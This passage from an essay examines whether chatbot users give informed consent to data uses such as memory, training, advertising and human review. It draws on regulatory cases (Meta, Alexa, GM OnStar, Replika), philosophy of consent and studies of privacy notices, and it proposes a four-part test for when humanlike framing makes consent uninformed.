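The groups' third argument is based on a 2020 FTC order and does not require evidence of what users believed. The order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice, document its safeguards and submit to independent assessments every two years. The FTC can request the assessment of this practice, and the groups asked it to do so and to publish its findings.

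According to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), chats with Meta AI affect the ads people see everywhere except the EU, the UK and South Korea as of early December 2026, and users have no setting to turn this off. Such a setting is practical, since ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot both let users turn off ad personalization.

A Japanese government working group has examined the same practice in a review of Google, LY Corporation, Meta and TikTok, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (2026). Meta confirmed that it uses adults' AI chats for advertising and said that its privacy policy explains this. All four companies said that opting out of ad use does not automatically delete the data, and that they may still use it for other purposes. The working group did not find that Meta had broken any rule, but it urged the government to find out soon how companies use data from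 conversational AI for training and ads.

Data now flows in the other direction too. Other businesses have long told Meta what people do on their websites and apps, and Meta has used this data to choose ads. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) announces that the company will also use it to personalize people's feeds and Meta AI's responses. If the user with diabetes buys a cookbook from a shop that shares its sales data, Meta AI could consider the purchase when she asks what to cook. Meta emphasizes that it is "not collecting any new data", but someone who accepted better-targeted ads did not thereby accept a chatbot that draws on her shopping. Users can turn the personalization off, although Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, points out that this does not stop Meta from receiving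 the data or using it to improve its services.

The newest dispute concerns Muse, an AI agent from Meta that can connect to a user's other apps. On November 23, 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state investigation into reports that Muse builds profiles of its users and may have shown some people other users' bank balances. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Knudsen demanded documents on any profile created "for every person in the user's life". Such a profile would raise the same problem as the other people's messages in the KakaoTalk conversations, because a user cannot consent for someone else. These are still allegations, and Meta had 30 days to respond.

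### Longer retention: children's recordings on Alexa

Parents who let a child use Amazon's Alexa voice assistant accepted that Amazon would receive recordings of the child's voice, but they had less reason to expect the company to keep those recordings forever. In May 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete them, and of sometimes keeping the written transcripts even then. Amazon had told users that they could delete their recordings.

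The government said that the promise of deletion was deceptive under the FTC Act. It also applied the federal rule on children's online privacy, which lets a company keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. Amazon said that it kept the recordings to respond to commands, to let parents review them and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. Responding to a command takes seconds, but improving speech recognition has no natural end, because children speak differently from adults and their recordings remain useful for training.

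Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. It also had to delete inactive child accounts and could not improve its products with data that people had asked it to delete. The government could demand a penalty because the children's privacy rule provides for one, whereas OkCupid had allegedly broken only the general ban on deception. The rule also limits how long companies can keep children's data, but no general federal rule does the same for adults. If a company kept an adult's chatbot conversations for years, that person would usually need a broken promise or a state law to challenge it.

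### Unclear enrollment: General Motors and OnStar

People buying General Motors (GM) cars were encouraged to join OnStar, the company's connected-vehicle service, and its Smart Driver feature, which GM often described as a way for drivers to assess their own habits. The FTC alleged that the enrollment process was so confusing that some people did not know they had joined Smart Driver. GM collected records of speeding, hard braking and late-night driving, as well as precise locations, which it logged every three seconds for some drivers. It sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse coverage.

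One customer told GM about signing up so that OnStar could track the car, and complained, "They said nothing about reporting it to a third party." The customer understood that the data was being collected, but not who else would get it. Chatbot users are often in a similar position.

The FTC objected that GM had neither adequately notified people nor obtained their affirmative consent. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2026, bars GM from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get affirmative express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Drivers can request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion. The settlement includes no financial penalty, according to ArcaMax, so drivers whose premiums rose receive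 no money from it.

The GM order goes further than OkCupid's. OkCupid must describe its practices truthfully, but GM must also obtain "affirmative express consent." In several recent orders on location data, the FTC has defined that term in almost the same words that European law uses for consent. The FTC, though, imposes this duty on individual companies after accusing them of wrongdoing, while the European standard applies to every company that relies on consent.

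### The European standard and the Replika decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a company to process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Consent is one of them. It has to be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, and each of those words adds a requirement:

- *Freely given* means that the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it.
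- *Specific* means that the person agrees to particular purposes. Permission for recipes does not extend to ads.
- *Informed* means that the person knows at least who is responsible for the data and what the purposes are.
- *Unambiguous* means that the person does something that clearly signals agreement. Silence and boxes ticked in advance do not count.

The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

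Under the FTC's test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something material. A company can pass this test and still lack valid consent under European law. A chatbot that opens with "We use everything you type here for advertising, and by typing you agree" misleads nobody, so the FTC would have little basis for a deception case. But the consent would be invalid in Europe if, for example, people could not refuse the advertising and still use the chatbot. A company can also break European law without misleading anyone if it has not worked out which legal basis it relies on.

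Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made a similar finding about Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. In February 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million because, at the time of the first order, the company had not identified a legal basis for the different ways it used people's data. The Garante also found the privacy notice inadequate and faulted Luka for having no way to check users' ages, even though the company said it excluded minors.

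The Garante did not need to identify a promise Luka had broken or a user Luka had misled. It ordered the company to bring its processing into line with the GDPR and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka could challenge the decision in an Italian court.

The GDPR requires consent to be "informed", but a regulator applying that standard mainly examines what the company told people. A notice can name the company and every purpose for using the data while the user still believes that her AI companion keeps her secrets. The GDPR makes it much harder for companies to obtain consent by default or by burying it in the terms, but it does not require them to test what people understood.

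### When European law allows personalization without consent

Companies in Europe often lawfully personalize products without consent by relying on another legal basis. The two most relevant here are contract and legitimate interests. Under the first, a company may use data it needs to provide what the person asked for, so a service that sells personal meal plans can adapt them to the customer's stated tastes. Google relies on the second to use Europeans' Gemini chats to improve its models. People can object to processing based on legitimate interests.

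In a 2023 ruling on Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to what the contract provides. The court doubted that personalizing content on a social network meets that test. It also held that Facebook's legitimate interests could not justify personalized advertising, because users cannot reasonably expect a company to use their data this way without their consent, even when the service is free. Health data has stronger protection. A company that deliberately stores a user's diabetes diagnosis to personalize later answers would generally need the user's explicit consent.

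Meta has since committed to letting its European users choose, from January 2026, between fully personalized ads and less personalized ones that use less of their data, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). It made this commitment to comply with the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest online platforms.

In Europe, Meta trains its AI on people's public posts unless they opt out by submitting an objection form, described in Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). Meta does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so a friend can make that decision for everyone in the conversation. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, raised problems with the original plan, and Meta paused and revised it. The regulator then asked Meta to assess how well its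 safeguards were working, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025).

Humanlike framing may be somewhat relevant in Europe because the legitimate-interests test considers what users reasonably expect. If a company presents its chatbot as a confidant, it is harder to argue that users expected the company to analyze their secrets for other purposes. A regulator could use the marketing as evidence against the company without having to show that it was false.

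### The part humanlike framing played

OkCupid broke a promise about who would receive users' data, and GM allegedly enrolled people through a confusing process. Humanlike framing, such as giving a product a name, voice or personality, played no part in either case.

The government's case against Amazon concerned how long the company kept Alexa recordings and whether deletion worked. Alexa's human name and human-sounding voice may make parents and children more comfortable talking to it, but the case did not depend on either.

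In the Iruda case, people submitted their messages to apps that analyzed relationships before the humanlike character existed, so it could not have influenced their decision. The character helps explain why Scatter Lab wanted the messages, since a chatbot meant to sound like a young woman needs examples of how young women write. Humanlike design can therefore increase a company's demand for personal data even when it doesn't mislead the people who supply it.

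Framing mattered more in the Replika case. Luka marketed the chatbot as a virtual friend that could improve people's emotional well-being, which was partly why the Garante worried about children and emotionally vulnerable users. But the finding that Luka lacked a legal basis did not depend on the friendly persona, since any software with the same gaps in its documentation would have broken the same rule.

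The Meta dispute is the only one of the six in which critics have explicitly linked humanlike design to data use, and no regulator has ruled on their argument. The groups that wrote to the FTC suggest in a footnote that friend-like personas and a non-judgmental tone help explain why people tell chatbots such intimate things. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, described to Roytburg an "illusion of privacy", in which people confide in what seems to be a neutral listener while handing the data to a company. Both arguments explain why the conversations are sensitive. To show that the framing also invalidated people's agreement, the critics would need evidence that users believed something false about advertising because Meta AI seemed like a friend, and that they would have chosen differently otherwise.

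## When a misunderstanding makes consent uninformed

Asking for that evidence makes sense only if a false belief can undo an agreement, and philosophers disagree about when it can. They have debated this mostly in relation to medicine, research on human subjects and sex, where a mistake usually does more harm than an unwanted advertisement. They call consent *valid* when it gives the other party permission. Someone who signs a form at gunpoint, for example, has agreed outwardly but has not given permission.

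### Notice, understanding or fairness

Companies would benefit most from the view that adequate notice is enough for consent, whether or not the user understands it. Some philosophers defend a version of this view for medical research. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything the researcher ought to disclose. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, describes Gopal Sreenivasan's similar view that participants need to understand only what it means to consent and, roughly, what will happen to them, such as an injection. Researchers must take reasonable steps to explain the rest, he holds, but a participant who doesn't understand the explanation has still consented.

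The main argument for this view is about responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* questions whether a doctor is to blame if a patient makes an uninformed choice because they didn't bother to follow a simple explanation. Dougherty applies the same reasoning to terms and conditions. If the terms are of reasonable length, people who accept them without reading them take responsibility for what they miss.

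Chatbot companies' notices hardly meet that condition, because a user would have to read so many documents. The argument also weakens once a company knows that its explanation has failed. Dougherty thinks a researcher may owe a typical participant in a low-risk study only an information sheet, but may have to talk it through with someone who says she did not understand it. Individual users seldom tell a company that they did not understand, but it can survey thousands of them. If a survey showed that half believed nobody could read their chats, the company could no longer plausibly call its privacy policy a reasonable attempt to inform them.

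Bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) start from the person's understanding instead. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, they define informed consent as intentionally authorizing a procedure, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. They distinguish authorizing from assenting. A child who submits to a school principal's spanking has assented to it but has not authorized it.

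They also distinguish this from "effective" consent, which only has to satisfy an institution's rules. In their example, Carol, who is 19, agrees after long discussion to give a kidney to her injured twin. She knows exactly what she is doing, but her state requires people to be 21 to consent to surgery, so her informed consent is not effective. Clicking "Accept" on a consent screen often gives effective consent that is not informed, because the click satisfies the company's procedure whatever the user understood.

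On this account, notice isn't necessary. A doctor who needs a kind of operation she performs on others can give informed consent without anyone explaining it to her, and so could an engineer who works on a chatbot's logging system. Other people need to be told, so someone has to decide which facts to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for disclosure in medicine: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what the particular patient would want to know. The last can require more disclosure than the other two. For example, a user whose cousin reviews chat transcripts for a living might care a great deal about human review, even if most people do not.

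Requiring understanding for valid consent is a problem because people often lack it. Patients regularly misunderstand basic facts after doctors have explained them, and many participants in clinical trials overestimate how much the trial will benefit them. Dougherty observes that malpractice would be widespread if valid consent always required them to understand what doctors must disclose.

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer object to requiring comprehension, partly for the researchers' sake. They argue that researchers need fair notice of when they can rely on someone's consent, and that researchers' responsibility for what participants understand has reasonable limits. They propose judging instead whether the transaction was fair. Their model does not make comprehension a condition of valid consent, as PRIMR, an American research-ethics organization,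 explains.

A chatbot company could make the same complaint, since it cannot see what users believe and has to know which chats it may train on. That is a good reason not to let people cancel an agreement retroactively just by saying they were confused. It is a much weaker defense when the company's own product name or chatbot caused the confusion, because misleading someone and then relying on their mistake is unfair even if consent does not require comprehension. A company can also prevent confusion more easily than a researcher can, because it shows the same screen to millions of people and can test it on a few hundred first.

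### Deception about something that matters to the person

*Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty, 2013) argues that deception removes consent when it conceals a deal-breaker, meaning a feature that would make the person unwilling to go ahead, all things considered. Suppose someone lets you dye her hair after you tell her the dye is chestnut brown, but you know it is pink. She has permitted you to make her hair brown, so if pink hair is a deal-breaker for her, you are acting without her consent. A lie about a feature she dislikes but would accept does not remove her consent.

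Dougherty uses the example to argue that deceiving someone into sex about any deal-breaker, even one's profession, is seriously wrong. Many people find that too strict, because it makes consent depend on whatever the individual cares about. *Deception and Consent* also describes a narrower view, held by Hugh Lazenby and Iason Gabriel, on which a deception defeats consent to sex only if the deceiver had a duty to disclose the fact. Standards also differ in commerce, where people accept some exaggeration from sellers but not deception about a product's critical features. "Your personal AI assistant" might count as acceptable exaggeration, but a false claim that "Nobody else can read this" could not.

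The deal-breaker account covers chatbots only partly, because Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief. A company that calls its product an assistant may only be leaving in place what users already assumed. This makes a difference only if the source of a mistake matters. In another of Dougherty's examples, which Taylor (2024) discusses in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Courtney refuses to store anything that a dictator once owned, and Candace asks her to store some antique skis that belonged to Stalin. In one version, Candace hides the skis' history, and in the other, neither of them knows it. Courtney believes the same thing and agrees to the same thing in both versions.

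On what Dougherty calls the "awareness-first" approach, valid consent depends on what Courtney is aware of, so she has not validly consented in either version. On the "duty-first" approach, it depends on whether Candace met her obligations, so only the version in which Candace hides the truth is a problem. Dougherty thinks both may be partly right. To show that her consent was invalid, a chatbot user would need to show only that she was mistaken under the first approach, but also that the company did something wrong under the second.

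In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue instead that the deceived person's consent in such cases can be valid but not cover what the other person did. This account suits personal data well. A user who turns on memory to get better recipes has validly agreed to that use. If the company then uses her diagnosis to choose advertisements, it has gone beyond what she agreed to, and nobody needs to find a defect in her original decision to show this.

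### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Unlike these theories, *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) deals directly with humanlike design. It develops an idea from an earlier law article by Margot Kaminski and colleagues, that designers should use humanlike features honestly. It then classifies the ways designers can use them dishonestly and the harms that can follow. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a blog post about a draft of the paper, describes a household robot as a projection of its manufacturer into people's personal space.

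A robot might close its eyes while still recording through a camera in its chest. People who see its eyes close will reasonably infer that it has stopped watching, because a person with closed eyes can't see. The design is dishonest because a humanlike feature leads people to a specific false conclusion about data collection. A robot whose closed eyelids covered its only camera would look just as human without misleading people about when it is recording.

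The same distinction is useful for chatbots. A warm tone is not dishonest merely because software produces it, and most of the empathetic-chatbot users Cao and colleagues interviewed knew that the software did not care about them. The tone becomes a problem for consent if it leads people to believe something false, such as that only the chatbot receives what they write. But showing that a feature is dishonest does not show that anyone would have acted differently without it, since people might undress in front of the robot even if they knew about the camera.

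### Murky consent

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) doubts that consent to data use can be meaningful in most cases, with or without humanlike design. People have too many companies to deal with, too little time and too many mistaken assumptions. Solove cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of respondents thought a privacy policy meant that a company kept all the information it collected confidential. Even after more than 25 years of studying privacy, Solove does not know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell.

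Solove proposes that the law should stop treating consent as something that is either present or absent. Most agreements about data would count as "murky consent", which gives a company only a weak and limited license. The company would have to meet four duties:

- It must obtain consent appropriately, with stricter methods for greater risks and no trickery.
- It must not thwart people's reasonable expectations about their data.
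- It must put their interests before its own.
- It must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

The duty to respect reasonable expectations would have the most immediate effect on chatbots. Solove argues that if people do not reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, adding a sentence about it to the privacy policy is not enough, whether the company uses opt-in or opt-out. He adds that opt-in can make companies feel entitled to do more with the data, because they have a record of express agreement.

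This is a realistic description of how people agree to personalization, but it is too broad because it covers nearly everyone. A company that explained itself well and one that relied on a misleading name could both end up with murky consent, unless the misleading name counted as trickery. We need a more specific test to tell when a particular misunderstanding removes even a weak license.

### A test in four parts

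Combining these arguments gives a test that none of these philosophers proposed in this form. A user's agreement to a data use is not informed consent if:

1. She has a false belief about the data flow.
2. The framing caused that belief or helped to sustain it.
3. A correct belief would probably have changed her choice.
4. The company could have corrected the belief at reasonable cost.

A misunderstanding makes consent uninformed only if it concerns who receives the data, for what purpose or for how long. A user who thinks her chatbot is fond of her may be wrong, but that alone is not a mistake about data. To find out what people believe, researchers have to ask them who can see a message before mentioning any possible answers, then compare their replies with what the company does. *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* (Bair, 2026) questions the usual picture of understanding as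 a private mental state that follows from receiving information. If that criticism is right, researchers should also observe what people can do with what they know, such as finding and deleting everything that contains a diagnosis.

To show that framing caused the belief, researchers need an experiment that changes only the framing. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who use a chatbot called an assistant believe that no person can read their chats, and that 45 of every 100 believe this when the same chatbot has a neutral name. The name then accounts for about 15 of the 60 mistaken users, and the other 45 would probably have been mistaken anyway. If a third of those 15 would have chosen differently with a correct belief, the name made consent uninformed for about 5 users in every 100. Nobody could identify those five, so this kind of evidence is more useful to a regulator than to an individual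 with a complaint.

The word "sustain" covers beliefs people already hold, which Dougherty's definition of deception leaves out. To test whether a humanlike name sustains a false belief, researchers would also need to give everyone the same accurate notice and see whether the belief persists more often among people whose chatbot has that name.

A false belief also has to affect the person's decision. Dougherty describes a surgeon who does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient does not want to become sterile, so his consent is invalid. If sterility had been irrelevant to his decision, the surgeon would still have been negligent, but the patient could not say he consented because of the omission.

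As with materiality in FTC law, the relevant choices include what a chatbot user types and which settings she uses. But materiality concerns reasonable consumers in general, and this part of the test concerns the user herself. People often predict their own behavior badly, so the best evidence would come from correcting their beliefs and giving them a real chance to change a setting or withdraw a message. Researchers would still need to know why people changed their minds. In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty warns that asking what someone would have done is only a rule of thumb. For example, a user might leave because a long explanation bored her, not because she objected to human review.

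The last part limits what a company owes its users. Dougherty imagines a researcher who gives a patient radium in 1900, not knowing that it is dangerous, and another who does so in 2000, knowing the danger but not mentioning it. Only the later researcher has failed in a duty to disclose. A company might likewise not know that its users are mistaken, but it can find out by surveying them, whereas no researcher in 1900 could have found out that radium was dangerous. The relevant burdens are those of correcting the belief, such as design work, testing and users' time. If the company loses revenue because informed users refuse, that loss is evidence that the mistake affected their choices, and does not count as one of these burdens.

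Consent can also be uninformed when only some of these conditions hold. Dougherty gives the example of a refugee trapped under rubble and a medic who does not speak the refugee's language. The medic uses gestures to propose moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up without knowing that being moved carries a 50% risk of paralysis. The medic has done everything possible, but the refugee has not validly consented to that risk. Some facts are so important that the person has to understand them, no matter who is responsible for the mistake. The four-part test is therefore best suited to deciding whether a company is responsible for a misunderstanding.

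### One diagnosis, four uses

Suppose the user with diabetes thinks of her chatbot as a discreet assistant when she tells it her diagnosis. She may have given informed consent to some of the company's uses of that message but not to others. Researchers have not measured people's beliefs about this exact case, so the test can show what informed consent to each use depends on, but not whether she gave it.

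**Remembered for later chats.** If the user believes that each conversation starts afresh, as some people Zhang and colleagues interviewed did, the name "memory" did not cause her mistake, because it suggests the opposite. Knowing the truth might not change her choice either, since she may be glad not to explain her diagnosis every time she wants a recipe. Her consent to memory therefore probably passes the test. But if she tells the chatbot to forget the diagnosis, it agrees as a friend would, and she concludes that no record remains, the humanlike word "forget" has supported a false belief about retention. If she would otherwise have deleted the original chat too, and one sentence would have told her to, her decision to leave it there was uninformed.

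**Used for training.** Where the company offers a switch, she loses almost nothing by refusing training, because her recipes stay the same. Even a mild objection could change her choice, and a sentence beside the switch could correct her mistake. It is doubtful, though, that humanlike framing caused the mistake. She may never have thought about training, because the default setting did not require her to. People also expect a human assistant to learn from experience, so the framing could even make some users suspect that the company trains on their chats. If she never considered the matter, the company may well lack her consent because she authorized nothing, and changing the chatbot's name would not fix that.

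A user who tells an AI assistant her diagnosis may infer that nobody will use it to advertise to her, because human assistants are supposed to act for their employers, not for companies that want to sell them things. Whether she is mistaken depends on the provider. She is right about Claude, which has no ads. OpenAI's terms leave open whether a stored diagnosis could influence a later ad, so an outsider can't say whether she is mistaken until the company settles that point.

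If a user's belief about how a chatbot uses her data is false, whether her consent is uninformed also depends on what she would have expected without the humanlike framing and what she would lose by refusing. Many people assume that free services use their data for ads, and a user who assumed this of her chatbot would not be mistaken. Someone who can turn off ad personalization and keep using the chatbot is more likely to act on a correction than someone who would have to stop using it. A company could easily explain beside an ad which earlier conversation had influenced it.

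Human review of messages is the use most likely to meet all four conditions. At companies such as OpenAI and Google, people can read users' messages, but either a discreet persona or an "AI" label could encourage users to believe that no one can. Many people would write differently about a diagnosis if they knew that a stranger might read the message, and the company could tell them in one line.

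However, a correct belief about human review must also be accurate about its scale. "Our staff read your chats" would alarm more people than "A reviewer may read a small share of chats, with account details removed", and the second might change few people's behavior. An experiment that used only the first version would exaggerate how much the misunderstanding mattered. Consent is much more clearly uninformed if the chatbot plays a therapist and promises confidentiality, because the false belief then comes from the company's own product.

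### No one understands every technology

The test requires users to understand only what will happen to their data. Critics can object that it holds chatbots to a standard no other product meets, since people fly without understanding jet engines and take medicines whose chemistry they could not describe. But the test doesn't require users to know how a chatbot works, just as passengers can know where a plane is going without knowing how its engines work.

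A harder version of the objection is that even data flows are too complicated for people to understand, as Solove argues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that consent is still valid if people know they understand poorly and go ahead anyway. Dougherty similarly thinks people can accept some risks they do not fully grasp, provided they know roughly how large the risks are.

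Humanlike names have a disadvantage that technical jargon does not. A user who reads "retrieval-augmented generation" on a settings screen knows that she doesn't understand it, so she can be cautious or ask, but if she reads "memory", she thinks she already understands. If she is wrong about who else can see what the chatbot stores, she has no reason to find out, so she doesn't suspect the risk and cannot knowingly accept it.

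### Personalization has real benefits

A chatbot that remembers a diagnosis can stop suggesting unsuitable recipes. Someone who has a long medical history or finds typing difficult may find a chatbot useful only if they don't have to repeat what they have told it. Solove accepts that some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services. Dougherty argues more generally that consent exists both to protect people and to let them do valuable things together. If valid consent required too much, people would lose benefits they want.

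The third part of the test accounts for these benefits. The more a user gains from personalization, the less likely a correct belief would have changed her choice, and so the less likely her misunderstanding makes her consent uninformed. But each use of the data has to be judged separately. Better recipes are a reason to accept memory, but not human review or advertising, unless the company could not offer the recipes without them.

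The benefits of personalization are also a reason to offer it, but they don't justify leaving people mistaken about it. A company could reply that correcting the misunderstanding does harm, because a user alarmed by a warning about reviewers might turn off everything, including a memory feature she would have valued. Similarly, some patients develop symptoms because a doctor told them to expect them, and most philosophers who have written about this problem support withholding certain information when the effect would be severe and unavoidable. But the chatbot user's loss can be prevented or reversed, because the company can explain that memory and review are separate, offer separate switches, and let her turn memory back on the next day.

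### Users may know and not mind

Some people use the chatbot with a fairly accurate idea of where their data goes, so they have no misunderstanding for the test to correct. Others have a false belief but would accept the truth just as readily. Dougherty describes a patient who thinks a doctor is going to photograph his stomach, when the doctor plans to take a tissue sample. The patient says he is happy with either, so he has validly consented to the biopsy despite his mistake. A user who thinks "They probably don't read these, but I don't care if they do" has likewise consented to having their chats reviewed.

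A user who leaves a setting alone has said nothing about either possibility, so companies cannot treat her silence like the patient's statement that he accepted both procedures. Asking her afterwards is not fully reliable, because people value their data less when sharing is the default. If most users did not mind after an accurate explanation, the company would have good evidence that their misunderstanding was harmless, and the minority who did mind would have had a chance to refuse.

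### Whether the test is paternalistic

Any test that overrides what a user has clicked risks treating her as unable to run her own life. Solove's proposal is more open to this criticism than the four-part test, because under its duty to avoid unreasonable risk, a regulator could invalidate an agreement that the user fully understood and wanted. Solove defends this by comparing it to other law, which lets people choose to become firefighters but does not let them consent to risks from flammable products.

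The four-part test does not forbid any use of data. A user who knows that strangers may read about her diagnosis and agrees anyway has given informed consent, even if her doctor and family think she is foolish. But the third part of the test leaves room for paternalism, because somebody has to judge what a user would have chosen. A regulator who relies on surveys will be guessing from other people's answers, and may cancel an agreement that the user would have kept.

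John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a bridge, unaware that it will collapse, shows when such a guess is justified. If there is no time to warn him, someone may hold him back on the assumption that he does not want to fall. A chatbot company, however, has time to warn its users. Before the woman with diabetes sends her message, the company can tell her who may read it, so nobody has to guess what she would have decided.

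## Which notices, controls and rules improve understanding

A warning shown before a user sends a message can change what she types, what she believes about who will see it, or both. Informed consent depends on what she believes, but most researchers have measured what people type. If she learns from a warning that reviewers see a small share of chats and types her diagnosis anyway, the warning has informed her, but a study that counted disclosures would record it as a failure.

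### Shorter notices and better-timed warnings

Rewriting the notice is the cheapest remedy. *Improving consumer comprehension* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019) reports that shortening, simplifying and illustrating terms can help people understand them in laboratory settings, and that more people click to read terms when told it will take only five minutes. But in the studies that the legal scholar Ryan Calo reviewed in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012), turning privacy policies into tables, icons or labels improved understanding only marginally, even assuming that people read them. Chatbot users often skip notices that laboratory participants would usually read.

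A prominent notice can also reduce a company's sales. The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) describes research in which such notices made customers feel vulnerable and could drive them away. The effect weakened when the researchers added wording that suggested the company meant well. This makes it harder to improve chatbot notices, because the wording that keeps customers is a mild form of the friendliness that may mislead them.

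Users are more likely to notice a warning that appears as they press "send". For *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built an imitation of ChatGPT with a panel that opened whenever a message contained a name, email address, phone number, street address, date of birth or Social Security number. The panel listed what it had found and offered to replace it with a label, a fake value or, in some cases, something vaguer. It also had shortcuts to the memory and training settings and a short privacy Q&A. Ten computer science students used the chatbot for tasks such as summarizing emails and searching a lease, first without the panel and a few days later with it. The researchers told them only afterwards that the study was about privacy.

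Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of protecting anything and pasted in most of the sensitive details. With the panel, eight masked some or all of what it flagged, according to a second paper on the same sessions, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026). Everyone used the panel in the later session, so practice or a growing suspicion about the study's purpose may explain part of the difference.

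The students' understanding changed much less. In surveys at least a week before and after the sessions, the number who described masking individual details as a way to protect themselves rose from three to ten, because they had learned the technique by using it. But their ideas about what makes information sensitive, and why protecting it matters, barely changed. Only two students opened the questions and answers, and only one read any of them, so they learned almost nothing from the text.

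Some students also relied on the panel to find sensitive details. Four either saw details it had not flagged, such as a bank account number, or realized there might be some, but did not try to remove them. Only one student looked for details the panel had missed.

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues see the first session as an example of the "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about privacy and then disclose freely. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reports a field experiment that traces such behavior to uncertainty about risk. If that is right, pointing out a Social Security number in a lease doesn't solve the main problem. A student can see the number if she looks, but she doesn't know who will receive it or what they will do with it, and the masking buttons don't provide that information.

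### Humanlike cues as warnings

Calo proposed "visceral" notice, which informs people through their experience of a product instead of through text. For example, a phone camera makes a shutter sound so that people nearby know somebody has taken a picture. Visceral notice could also use humanlike design to put people on their guard. Calo (2009) had already argued in *People Can Be So Fake* that people react to humanlike technology as if a person were present, which includes feeling observed. A website could use that feeling to make hidden tracking noticeable. Calo imagined that each advertising network following a visitor might have a small character that ran onto the bottom of the screen, and that the visitor could click on it to opt out.

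Calo wanted visceral notice to make people aware of data collection, and did not count a drop in disclosure as a success in itself. But the supporting experiments mostly measured behavior. In one, people paid for coffee on the honor system more often when a picture of eyes was nearby. Nobody was watching them, so if the picture affected their beliefs at all, it gave them a false one.

Victoria Groom and Calo tested the idea in 2011 with a mock search engine. They compared ordinary and simplified privacy policies with design features such as informality, humanlike cues and reminders of the user's own presence. They concluded that the design features affected disclosure and concern, while privacy policies generally did not. Calo reports preliminary results in which people disclosed more on a casual website than on a formal one, and also believed the casual site collected and kept less information.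 This is rare evidence that a system's tone can change what people believe about their data. If it holds for chatbots, an easygoing voice could make users think the company keeps less of what they type. But the result concerns formality and does not show that a humanlike figure improves people's understanding.

A larger experiment found that such a figure may make people less cautious rather than warning them. Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and Monteleone (2021), in *Nudging online privacy behaviour with anthropomorphic cues*, asked 1,217 people in Germany, Italy, Poland and the UK to look up answers with a mock search engine. Participants could choose some of the questions, and certain choices, such as naming a celebrity born in the same year as themselves, gave away personal information. One group saw a plain page, another saw a picture of a woman who looked like a customer service agent,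 and a third saw the same woman turn her head and follow the cursor with her eyes.

With the plain page, 50% of participants chose at least one revealing question, compared with 59% with the still picture and 57% with the moving one. Only the increase for the still picture was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers counted how many revealing questions each person chose. People felt slightly more observed by the moving picture than by the still one (3.53 against 3.26 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more careful.

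The researchers suggest that the pictured woman made people trust the site, which offset any feeling of being watched. Her role may have mattered too, since she looked like someone whose job is to help, and the words under her picture asked what the user would like to search for. A security guard might have had a different effect. The pages with the woman also linked to the site's privacy policy, which may have reassured people who take any such policy as a promise of confidentiality.

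Chatbots are a poor place for this kind of warning in any case, because they already talk like people and users confide in them. Another of Calo's proposals, which he calls "showing", suits them better. It means showing a particular person what a company has done with her data. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, let volunteers in a testing program review and approve the data it had collected before the data left their computers. A chatbot company could likewise mark conversations that had influenced an advertisement or that a reviewer had opened. The user with diabetes would then learn about human review from her own chat history. This would be difficult for Google, which protects users by disconnecting chats from their accounts before reviewers see them. Google would have to keep that link to tell her which of her chats reviewers had read.

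### Editing a conversation afterwards

A control can protect people even if they learn nothing from it. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject on which honest answers can be embarrassing. One group submitted their transcripts unchanged, another could edit them freely, and a third could edit them with software that underlined identifying details and suggested a placeholder or vaguer wording.

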